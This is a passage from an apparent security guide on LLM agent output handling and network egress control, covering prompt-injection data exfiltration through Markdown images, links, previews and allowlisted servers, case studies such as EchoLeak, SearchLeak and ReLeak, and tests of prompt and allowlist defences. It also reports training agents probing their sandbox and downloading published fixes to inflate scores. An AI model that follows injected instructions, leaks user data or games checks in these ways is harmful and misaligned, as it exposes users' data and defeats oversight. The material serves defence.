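Many chat pages also convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, into HTML. Markdown's syntax for images and links uses brackets and parentheses, which HTML encoding does not change, so an encoded reply can still make the browser load an image from an untrusted server.

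### When the model's text is supposed to run

Encoding makes the next program treat text as data, so it can't help when the user wants that program to interpret the text as code. Suppose an employee at a shop asks the agent for an HTML email announcing a sale. The chat window should encode the HTML to show it as code, but a preview has to render it. The shop can display the preview in an isolated frame with scripts turned off.

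The same difficulty arises when the model writes a whole database query, such as one to find this month's late parcels, because there is no separate value to put in a placeholder. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot whose database account could read and change every table. An outsider could ask in plain English for everything in the user table, and the model would write a valid query for it. The request contained no SQL for a filter to find, and the query contained no encoding error.

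The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers not to run a model's SQL directly and to use strict query builders where possible. For the late parcels, the model could fill in a form with a region, a status and two dates, and ordinary code would write the query. The form's designer can list every kind of query it allows, but it can't handle questions the designer didn't foresee.

A more flexible option is to let the model write SQL and have software parse it before the database runs it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend rejecting destructive operations, limiting queries to a list of permitted tables and using a read-only account. A read-only query can still copy every customer's address, so the database also has to enforce the staff member's access rights.

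Like shell commands, general-purpose code needs a sandbox, and its output is still untrusted. If the code prints the order note, the page that displays the output has to encode it like any other text.

### Old vulnerabilities behind a new interface

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's study (August 2026) covers eight classes of web vulnerability that an attacker can reach through a language model. Five come from documented cases and three from scenarios they constructed. They argue that the vulnerability usually already exists in a component that trusts its input too much, and that the model passes the attacker's influence to that component.

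They tested one class, server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to contact addresses that the attacker can't reach. Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its agent's only tool fetches any web address. An administrative service on the same machine accepts requests only from that machine. In the first four scenarios, the attacker asks the agent directly to test whether a port is open, read user records, change data, or change data through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asks about the concert.

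They ran each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026. They also tried a stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt stopped every direct attack, so the last column of the table shows results only for the planted review.

| Model | Test a port | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
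|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same application was therefore highly vulnerable or apparently safe depending on which model the developer used. The rise from 6 to 10 for Llama may not be due to the stricter prompt, because the attack changed too. The planted review now included a claim that the list of permitted addresses had been extended. The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, where each could influence the next, so ten successes are weaker evidence than they would be from separate trials. Even so, Llama's result shows that a list of permitted addresses in a prompt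 can fail completely, because the model has to enforce it.

The study measured only one defence, the stricter prompt. For the other classes, the table shows where Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend stopping the attack, but they did not test those recommendations.

| Class | What goes wrong | Recommended defence | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database runs a harmful query | Parameters for values; limits on queries the model writes | Application |
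| Cross-site scripting | The browser runs code in a reply | Encoding or sanitisation for the context | Application |
| Template injection | The template engine evaluates a reply | A rule against writing template code | Prompt |
| Command injection | A tool runs an extra command | Limits on what a compromised tool can contact | Network |
| Insecure direct object reference | A lookup returns someone else's record | Lookups only among records the user may see | Application |
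| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile page uses the user's login to alter the agent's memory | Proof that the request came from the real site; confirmation of important changes | Application |
| XML external entities | An XML parser opens a file or address named in a document | Turning off this feature of the parser | Application, then network |
| Server-side request forgery | The server contacts an internal address | Addresses built by the application; blocked internal destinations | Application and network |

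The defences for template and command injection are the weakest in the table. A prompt rule works only if the model follows it, and a network limit applies only after the command has run. Fixed templates and argument arrays would stop both attacks earlier.

Encoding does not prevent insecure direct object references, because an order number contains no special characters to encode. The study cites a public chatbot that gave out customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied a valid order number. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the server never checked who was asking.

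### A misleading sentence

Improper output handling fell from fifth place in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM applications to tenth in the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now also covers terminals and software that automatically loads outside resources mentioned in a reply. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and a quarter to data from 7,714 recorded incidents. The ranking is relative, so the fall doesn't mean that unencoded output has become less dangerous.

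Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. According to Invicti, OWASP's explanation is that people and software now act on what models write, so a mistaken answer can lead to a mistaken action.

Encoding does not prevent false statements in the agent's output. If a hostile ticket makes the agent write "The customer has already returned the parcel", a correct encoder delivers that sentence unchanged to the staff member, who may then approve a refund. The shop can show the return status straight from the order record instead. It can also put the agent's text in a clearly marked box, so that staff are less likely to mistake it for a warning from the shop's own system.

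## Links and images in the agent's reply

When the agent's reply contains an image, the browser requests it as soon as the reply appears, and the request can carry customers' data to a stranger. Staff have no chance to stop the request, whereas they can doubt a false sentence before acting on it.

### A leak without a tool call

An image in Markdown consists of a short description and a web address. The address names a server, but it can also include a path and parameters, as in `https://images.example/parcel.png?order=1047`, and whoever writes the address decides what goes in them. If a hostile ticket has taken over the agent, the leak works like this:

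1. The model adds an image to its summary. The address names the attacker's server and contains text from the conversation, such as a customer's name and street.
2. The chat page converts the Markdown into an HTML image.
3. The staff member's browser requests the address to find out what to display.
4. The attacker's server writes the requested address to its log, where the attacker reads the name and street.

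The server doesn't have to return a visible picture. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (Willison, 2024) describes an early version of this attack from April 2023, in which Roman Samoilenko used a single-pixel image to take data from ChatGPT conversations.

The shop's check on tool calls can't stop this step, because displaying a reply is not a tool call, and an allowlist on the agent's server doesn't cover the staff member's browser.

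Encoding the address correctly doesn't help either, because it ensures that the browser reads the address as written, which is what this attacker wants.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI began checking URLs in December, but not in its iOS and macOS apps. Rehberger counts dozens of similar flaws in AI products since then.

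### Automatic loading and clicking

A browser normally requests a link's address only when the user clicks it, so an attacker who can't get an image displayed has to tempt the user into clicking a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link in invisible characters. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

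A click is weak evidence that the person agreed to send the data. The visible text of a link needn't match its address, and few people read the parameters. Showing the full address helps, but encoded data can look like the long codes that ordinary addresses contain.

Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a link's address to show a preview, and PromptArmor points out that this makes the same kind of network request as clicking. If the shop's staff talk to the agent through one of these apps, a plain link can leak data as soon as the agent replies, without a click. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, passes on a remedy from Rehberger, who says that software that posts to Slack can switch off previews for each message.

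### What the shop can block

The table lists the main controls.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show Markdown as plain text | Images, disguised links and formatting | Apps that turn bare addresses into links or previews; a person who copies the address |
| Remove images | Automatic requests for images that the filter recognises | Links and previews; images written in a form the filter misses |
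| Replace addresses outside a list | Images and links that name unlisted servers | Listed servers that store or forward data; forms the filter misses |
| Content Security Policy | The browser's requests for images from unlisted servers | Listed servers; clicks on links; other programs |
| Image proxy | Direct contact between the browser and outside servers | Data in the address, if the proxy requests whatever the model wrote |
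| Allow only addresses that existed before the conversation | New addresses that contain private data | The choice among existing addresses |

Plain text is the simplest option, but staff would lose tables and bold type. The shop would probably lose little by removing images, since a ticket summary rarely needs one. A sanitiser that keeps only a few harmless HTML elements, such as paragraphs and tables, is more dependable than a filter that searches the Markdown for images, because Markdown has more than one way to write them.

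Some vendors use domain allowlists instead. Willison reports that in 2024 GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images from untrusted domains. In later posts, Willison (2026) notes that Salesforce added a similar restriction on the links its agent writes.

A Content Security Policy (CSP) moves the check into the browser. A website sends this set of rules with a page to list the servers from which the browser may load images, scripts and other resources. The shop could permit images only from its own site. When a reply contains an image from elsewhere, the browser sends no request for it. The rule applies however the image got onto the page, so it can block an image that a filter missed. If a listed server redirects the browser to another one, the browser checks the new server too.

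However, a CSP can't control what a listed server does with the requests it receives. Google restricted images in its Bard chatbot to addresses under google.com, but anyone could run a small program at one of those addresses. The writing assistant Writer permitted images from cloudfront.net, a delivery network on which an attacker could also host files. In January 2026, Willison reported a similar flaw in the email app Superhuman. Its policy permitted docs.google.com, where Google Forms saves data sent in an address. Listing a shared domain can therefore expose data to anyone able to receive it there.

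A CSP also doesn't stop staff from clicking a link, and it has no effect on an email program that displays the same text.

An image proxy is a server that fetches outside images for the browser. It hides the staff member's IP address, and it allows a stricter CSP because the browser only has to contact the proxy. But if the proxy fetches any URL it receives, it passes the customer's name and street on to the attacker. To protect the data, the proxy also has to restrict which URLs it fetches.

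The shop could avoid this decision by copying the photographs attached to a ticket when the ticket arrives, before the agent reads anything. The model would refer to "photo 2", and the page would display the shop's own copy. No outside server would receive a request that depended on the conversation.

### Addresses that existed before the conversation

A support agent can work without outside images, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT has to open pages from all over the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's server, and checking only the first site doesn't catch this. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

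OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. A program called a crawler explores the web as a search engine does and builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so the addresses it records are unlikely to contain a user's private data. Before ChatGPT loads an image or page automatically, software looks for the full address in the index. If the address is missing, either the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the address may include information from the conversation and has to approve the request.

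OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers page visits in the company's Atlas browser and searches in its Deep Research tool. It is meant only to keep the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false statements or injected instructions.

Data can also leak through the agent's choice of address. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. An attacker whose website has many indexed pages can assign a meaning to each page and read a message from the sequence of pages the agent requests. Choosing one of N pages reveals up to log₂ N bits, so k requests reveal up to k log₂ N. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits. An attacker with ten pages, one for each digit, needs six requests to learn the code, while an attacker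 with 1,000 pages needs two.

Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in one session. The attack would still work, but the attacker with ten pages would need eight requests instead of six, because the product 10 × 9 × 8 × ... doesn't pass a million until the eighth factor. A cap on automatic requests to unfamiliar sites would limit the leak more directly, though it would also interrupt some legitimate research.

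Anthropic gave Claude's tool for fetching web pages a similar rule with a looser definition of an existing address. The tool accepted addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, but it also followed links in pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this. Paul's website offered Claude a link for each letter, and each page led to more links, so Claude could spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Claude hadn't composed any of the addresses, but Paul's site could generate them during the conversation, which an independent index would not have allowed. Anthropic stopped the tool from following such links.

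Exempting addresses in the user's own message is also risky, because many applications paste outside text into that message. If the shop's software did this with a ticket, an address from the ticket's author would count as the staff member's. Willison raised this problem in 2025, when Anthropic released the fetching tool to developers.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, meetings and files, so it handles confidential data alongside text from outsiders. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that researchers at Aim Labs developed in January 2025. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions and puts internal data into the address of an image.

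Microsoft had three controls in place:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. It was looking for text that resembled commands to an AI, but the email read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies. Markdown lets a writer put the address beside the link text or in a separate note further down, and the filter overlooked the separate notes.
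- A CSP blocked images from unlisted servers. This works only if the listed servers don't contact others on request, but a Microsoft Teams preview service did.

If the attacker had used only the gap in the link filter, the employee would have had to click a link for the attack to work. The Teams service made the attack "zero-click" because the browser could automatically load an image through it.

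Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the attack in June, and had no evidence that anyone had used it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the type of link the filter had missed from outside content. This fixes the filter, but not the wider problem of allowlisted servers that fetch other addresses.

EchoLeak has been called the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a production AI system. That claim is doubtful, since Rehberger had reported a zero-click leak from ChatGPT two years earlier.

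### SearchLeak, June 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained text for Copilot's search box, and when an employee clicked it, Copilot treated the text as the employee's instructions. It searched the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. Email titles sometimes include login codes that an attacker could use.

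Copilot guarded against dangerous HTML by wrapping each finished reply in a code block, which makes the browser show the content as text. But the page displayed the reply as the model wrote it, so the browser requested the image before Copilot added the code block.

The CSP would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, which wasn't on its list. But it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. The browser sent a request to Bing, and Bing's servers then requested the attacker's address, which contained the data. A page's CSP doesn't apply to requests that a server makes. A request through the Teams service had bypassed the policy in the same way a year earlier.

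Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and that nobody had reported active attacks. Varonis recommends sanitising text when the page displays it. It also advises companies to review their CSPs for any server that fetches addresses supplied by users.

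### ReLeak, December 2026

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more attacks on Copilot from the team that found EchoLeak, now part of the security firm Cato Networks. As in EchoLeak, each attack starts with an email that the employee never has to open, and Copilot follows the email's instructions while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions again failed to stop the attacks. The attacks differ in how the data leaves.

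One attack sends the data out through an image, much like SearchLeak's last step. Copilot puts the data into an image address, the browser loads the image automatically, and Bing is the intermediary, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) also describes. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click. Antipov doesn't mention a race between the browser and the sanitiser, so this attack probably repeats the failure of the server list but not the timing failure. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 15 November, five months after Varonis published its warning about such servers. The earlier repair evidently left some route through Bing open.

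In another attack, Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. When Microsoft's servers process new files in its storage services, OneDrive and SharePoint, they request the link. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. As with Bing, a Microsoft server requested an address the model had written. But this request didn't come from a web page, so the chat page's CSP couldn't have stopped it, and a filter on chat replies wouldn't have examined the file. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 11 November.

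In the remaining attack, Cato's researchers broke the isolation of the sandbox where Copilot can run Python code, a different failure from SearchLeak's two. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox has no network traffic in or out, but the researchers' code sent the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft repaired the sandbox first, on 17 September. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

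Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August and knew of no affected customers. Faisal quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. This criticism seems fair for the image attack, because Microsoft could have checked every server on its list for the behaviour EchoLeak had exposed. It is harsher when applied to the other two attacks, which exploited Copilot's ability to write files and run code.

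Cato's researchers also had AI agents generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can do the same, so companies should expect them to find an overlooked link format or a forgotten server on an allowlist sooner.

### The browser as part of the agent's network

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image attack, the employee's browser made the first request. The browser is therefore part of the agent's outbound network, even though it runs on another machine and the agent has no tool to control it. The same is true of any other program that fetches URLs found in the agent's output, including chat apps that build previews, email programs, and servers that process saved files.

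A tool call can look harmless if the server ignores what happens to its output. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The user was entitled to all the data in the message, so a check on the recipient would have passed. But the message could contain outside images, and when the user opened it, the requests for those images could carry data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without logging in. If the shop lets its agent email staff freely, the mail tool should send only plain text, or the staff's email program should block outside images.

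Reading the agent's replies is a poor way to find such leaks. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that preview web addresses automatically, which lets injected instructions reach the model. The attack caused an unintended outbound request about 89% of the time, while the user saw a harmless reply. Safety checks that examined only the output missed 95% of the successful attacks. The attacker could also split the data across several requests to evade checks that inspect requests one at a time, although this made the attack less reliable and cut one measure of leakage by 73%. These rates come from a local test system and may not apply to commercial products, but they support monitoring network traffic as well as replies.

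The shop can log connections from the agent's server. For staff browsers, it can set the CSP to report blocked images, which would reveal a hostile ticket that triggered a request to an unlisted server. An image loaded through a listed server such as Bing produces no report, because the browser permits the request.

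## Limiting where an agent can connect

A Content Security Policy limits the requests a staff member's browser makes, but the agent's own server needs a separate limit on its egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or network. An egress allowlist denies this traffic by default, as the shop's server does with tool calls. The idea is older than agents. Under NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, organisations should permit only connections that are "essential and approved".

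The shop's agent needs to connect to only a few destinations, such as the order server, the mail service, the model provider and the courier's tracking site. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats egress control as mandatory for coding agents, partly because limiting outbound connections makes it harder for an attacker to control the machine remotely.

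### Enforcing the list outside the agent

An egress allowlist applies complete mediation to network connections, so the agent must not be able to change or bypass the check.

A check in the agent's own code can inspect the address in a page-fetching call, but NVIDIA points out that it can't observe or control the programs that a shell command starts. Limits on connections should therefore be enforced by the operating system, which handles every program's connections, or by the network outside the machine.

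Many products send traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs and can refuse some of them. Programs told to use the proxy can ignore that setting and connect directly. Anthropic therefore gives sandboxed commands in its coding agent, Claude Code, no direct route to the network. They can reach only a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all, even to a host on the allowlist. This breaks most database software, which Anthropic suggests running outside the sandbox, where the allowlist doesn't apply.

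Where the proxy must run depends on the agent's privileges. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under restrictions like those companies impose. Its proxy runs on the same machine as the agent but under the administrator's account, and a firewall rejects any traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy. This works only if the agent can't gain administrator rights. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that had administrator rights inside their sandbox and could rewrite almost any file there, so its proxy ran outside the sandbox. This caution seems justified, because agents in 25 training environments probed the platform itself, for instance by trying to kill the process that ran their commands.

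The rule also has to be working before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues first run a set of probes in each sandbox. Some probes attempt forbidden connections, including through known workarounds such as using a bare IP address or starting a second program. Others confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, they discard the sandbox and start another. By contrast, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, though administrators can change this.

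### One request from start to finish

Suppose a staff member asks where a parcel is, and the agent requests `https://track.courier.example/parcels/1047`. Each stage of the request reveals something different to check:

1. Name lookup. A program asks a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), which IP address belongs to `track.courier.example`. The resolver can check the name.
2. Connection. The program connects to that address. A firewall can check the address and the port number, but the connection doesn't contain the name.
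3. Encryption. The program and the courier's server set up encryption using TLS, the protocol behind `https`. The program usually states the host name before encryption begins, so equipment along the route can check it.
4. Request. The program sends the method, such as GET to read or POST to submit, and the path, `/parcels/1047`. Only a proxy that decrypts the traffic can check these.
5. Redirect. The courier's server may reply with another address to try, and the program starts again from the name lookup.

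If the program uses a proxy, it gives the proxy the host name, and the proxy does the lookup and makes the connection.

A DNS lookup can leak data even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name under it. If a hijacked agent looks up a name that combines a customer's postcode with the attacker's domain, the lookup sends the postcode to the attacker's server.

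NVIDIA recommends limiting agents to trusted resolvers. This stops an agent from querying an attacker's server directly, but an ordinary resolver forwards unfamiliar names to whichever server is responsible for them, which may be the attacker's. The resolver therefore also has to refuse names that aren't on the list. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, from October 2026, lets agents connect only to the cluster's resolver, the gateway to their tools and one model provider, but its printed rule lets them look up any name. This gap matters because the design assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent. Claude Code's proxy avoids the problem by checking each name against the list before looking it up.

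The owner of a domain name decides which address it leads to, and can point it at a machine on the agent's own network. Internal services often trust requests from nearby machines, as TicketOracle's administrative service did. Cloud providers also run metadata services, commonly at 169.254.169.254, where a program can find out about the machine it runs on and sometimes obtain credentials for the company's cloud account. The proxy should therefore check that the address returned by the lookup isn't internal, then connect to that same address, because a second lookup may return a different one.

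Davidovich and colleagues block connections to the metadata service and all private addresses, even when an allowlisted name resolves to them. Claude Code blocks names that resolve only to the metadata service or to the machine itself, but permits an allowlisted name that resolves to another machine on a private network, because companies host internal sites there. Before version 2.1.284, its proxy connected to any address an allowlisted name resolved to.

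GitHub's published allowlist for its Copilot coding agent includes 168.63.129.16, an internal address labeled as a metadata service of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure also uses this address to manage machines and answer name lookups, so blocking it completely may be impractical. A company that copies the list should still find out what its agents can do through this address.

**Redirects.** When a program behind a proxy follows a redirect, the proxy checks the new request like any other. But a tool that checks addresses itself will check only the first one if it then uses a library that follows redirects automatically. An attacker can exploit this through an open redirect, a page on a legitimate site that forwards visitors to any address in its parameters. The tool should treat each redirect as a new request and check the name and IP address again.

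### Addresses, names and paths

The table compares the three common kinds of rule.

| Rule | Example | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 203.0.113.7, port 443 | An ordinary firewall | Other sites at the same address |
| Host name | `track.courier.example` | A proxy, or a firewall that follows name lookups | Everything on that host; disguised requests if the proxy doesn't decrypt |
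| Host, path and method | GET requests under `track.courier.example/parcels/` | A proxy that decrypts | Data inside requests of the permitted form |

Rules based on IP addresses suit the shop's own servers, whose addresses rarely change. They work poorly for outside services, whose addresses do change, so Podala Narasimha uses host names for these. Some firewalls enforce host name rules by watching DNS lookups and allowing the addresses returned, but this can also allow other sites that share those addresses. Podala Narasimha reports that the standard Kubernetes network rules on Amazon's service don't accept host names, while Google's accept them but cap each name at 50 addresses.

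The same list can also permit different hosts in different products. GitHub treats a listed domain as including all its subdomains, while in Davidovich and colleagues' list a plain name permits only that exact host, and subdomains need a separate entry. If the shop copied their list into GitHub's settings, it would permit many more hosts than the original.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name the program gives it. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, where it names a permitted site to the proxy and a different one inside the encrypted request. If a shared delivery network hosts both sites, it may pass the request to the second. This weakness is limited to proxies that don't decrypt traffic, although Docker calls it "inherent to HTTPS proxying". Anthropic suggests a decrypting proxy for companies that need a stronger guarantee. Programs in the sandbox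 then have to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything they send, including passwords, which makes it an attractive target.

Zarov and colleagues use such a proxy. Each policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or refuse requests by host, path and method. Ready-made rules for common package sources come next, and the proxy refuses anything that no rule matches. It checks every request separately, since one encrypted connection can carry many. It returns the reason for a refusal, so that tools fail immediately instead of waiting. A logging mode records what a policy would refuse without blocking anything, which would let the shop find destinations it forgot to include before it enforces a list.

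### Connections that start somewhere else

A rule on the agent's server covers only connections that start there, but the agent can cause others to start elsewhere:

- A tool on another server makes its own connections. The shop's rule covers the agent's connection to the tool, so the tool's server needs its own allowlist.
- A mail or chat service delivers the agent's messages itself, so limiting the recipients is a job for the check on the tool call.
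- A connector, which links the agent to an account such as a shared drive, may run on the vendor's servers. The shop then depends on the permissions and settings that the vendor offers.
- The staff member's browser loads images and opens links from its own machine.

An agent that uses a hosted model can't work without connecting to the model provider, which receives everything in the model's input. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk, to be handled by contract and by keeping sensitive data out of the input.

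Coverage can be incomplete even on the agent's own machine. GitHub's firewall applies only to programs that Copilot starts through its shell tool, not to Model Context Protocol servers or the steps that prepare the machine. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover the page-fetching tool, local tool servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). A developer who lists three domains for shell commands may wrongly assume that the page-fetching tool follows the same list. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine to put these parts behind one boundary.

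### An allowlist against prompt defences

*Silent Egress* compared an allowlist with defences in the prompt, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the software added the page's content to an input that already held a secret key. An instruction in the page told the model to send the key to another server. The main experiment varied the instruction's position, the use of redirects to deliver the page, and whether the key left whole or in four pieces, with 30 runs for each of 16 combinations. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

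To test defences, the researchers put the instruction in the page's main text, asked for the key in one piece, and ran each defence 30 times. The allowlist contained four domains and required an exact match.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the key | Key reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
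| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

With the allowlist on, the injected instruction still took over the model in every run, but the key never left. A control outside the model should provide this protection even when the model is compromised. However, the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, so the perfect score shows that the check ran, but not whether it would stop an attacker who looks for a way through it.

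The filter's score is less impressive because it blocked addresses containing certain words, including "collect", which appears in the address used in the paper's example attack. An attacker could choose an address without those words. The experiment also tested filters on the content of requests. Oddly, when a filter checked for random-looking strings, the agent stopped trying to send the key at all. *Silent Egress* suggests that the model avoided such strings while the filter was active, but a filter that acts on finished requests can't influence the model before its first attempt.

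*Silent Egress* warns that adaptive attackers may disguise the data or use other channels. They could also send it through compromised legitimate sites, abandoned subdomains they have taken over, or open redirects. The experiment did not test leaks through DNS lookups, which a rule that covers only web requests would miss.

### What an allowlist costs

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions hinder ordinary work, not how well they stop attacks. They ran 12 coding agents three times on each of 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally under a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the file system read-only. The network allowlist contained 205 domains that developers commonly use, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's web version.

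The strict policy lowered every agent's task completion rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised its cost per task by 16% to 167%. These figures reflect all the policy's restrictions combined, so the network allowlist accounts for only part of the change.

The intermediate results suggest that the network list had a small effect. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the agents succeeded in 72.5% of runs without restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights, and 65.1% under the full policy. Adding the network, file and remaining privilege limits therefore lowered the success rate by 1.8 points. This may understate the effect of the network list, because some tasks that had already failed for lack of administrator rights might also have failed for lack of a connection.

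The standard solutions to 36 tasks needed resources from a total of 30 internet domains, only nine of which were on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues did not add the others, to avoid fitting the list to the test. Even so, the network rule alone made only one task impossible, which required a file available only from the AI company Hugging Face. For the rest, a listed site offered an equivalent, such as the same statistics packages from a different source.

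Finding these alternatives takes effort. In runs where agents ran into the network rule, they had an average of 10.5 connections refused, compared with 1.4 refusals in runs where they ran into the privilege limits. This persistence also makes refusals harder to use as an alarm, since about a quarter of the coding agents' runs under the strict policy included refused connections when nobody was attacking. Podala Narasimha calls a sudden rise in refused tool calls a strong sign of an injection attempt, which may hold for a support agent with four destinations.

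### Agents that need the open web

A list of 205 domains may suit a coding agent, but the sites a research agent needs often can't be predicted before it starts reading. A short list would make the research agent useless, and a long one would include many places where strangers can publish instructions or receive data. Allowlisting is therefore a poor fit for a single agent that browses freely and also reads private records, but developers can avoid building such an agent in a few ways.

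The shop could split the work between a research agent that can browse the web but not read orders and a support agent that can read orders but not browse the web. A hostile page could then take over the research agent without gaining access to customer data. The support agent can still leak private data in the questions it sends to the research agent, for example by asking about delays "for Ann Lee at 12 Mill Lane". A fixed form with fields for only a courier and a region would prevent this, but the support agent could no longer ask more unusual questions.

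Another option is to have an isolated component fetch pages with read-only access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for its coding agent, Codex, that permits only methods intended for reading, such as GET. This blocks uploads sent by POST, but a GET request can still carry data in its address, as the image attacks did. The component must therefore also either hold no private data or accept only addresses from the user or an independent index. Podala Narasimha applies CaMeL's separation of planning from reading to whole agents and gives the reading agent no outside access, but concedes that its summaries lose nuance.

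Developers can also write a narrower list for each task. Zarov and colleagues learned how narrow it may need to be when they trained agents to repair software. They had removed the published repairs from the files, but in one environment agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its repair from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. Blocking GitHub would not have been enough for Go projects, because the language's public package server also supplies later versions of them. The policy therefore blocks the project's own packages, and known copies of them, before it permits the rest of the server. The policy was meant to stop cheating, but an organization protecting data faces the same difficulty, because one host can offer both what a task needs and what the agent shouldn't reach.

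In Claude Code's automatic mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, a second model reviews them together with the command, and Claude Code allows the approved hosts only while that command runs. This avoids a permanent allowlist that grows with every task. But a hijacked model can list the attacker's server, so the protection then depends on the second model rejecting it and is no longer deterministic. Administrators who want a fixed boundary can lock the allowlist, and Claude Code then refuses to add hosts for individual commands.

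An allowlist can also change partway through a job. Zarov and colleagues prepare each sandbox under a broad policy and switch to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old policy so that the agent can't keep using it. The shop could do the same for research by letting an agent browse the open web first, then removing that access before it reads any orders. Anything it had read on the web, including injected instructions, would stay in its input, but it could send customers' data only through the few destinations still on the list.

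## Leaks through allowed destinations

Even a short allowlist can include a host that the shop trusts but through which customers' data reaches an attacker. The allowlist limits which machines the agent can send data to, but confidentiality depends on who can read the data once it arrives.

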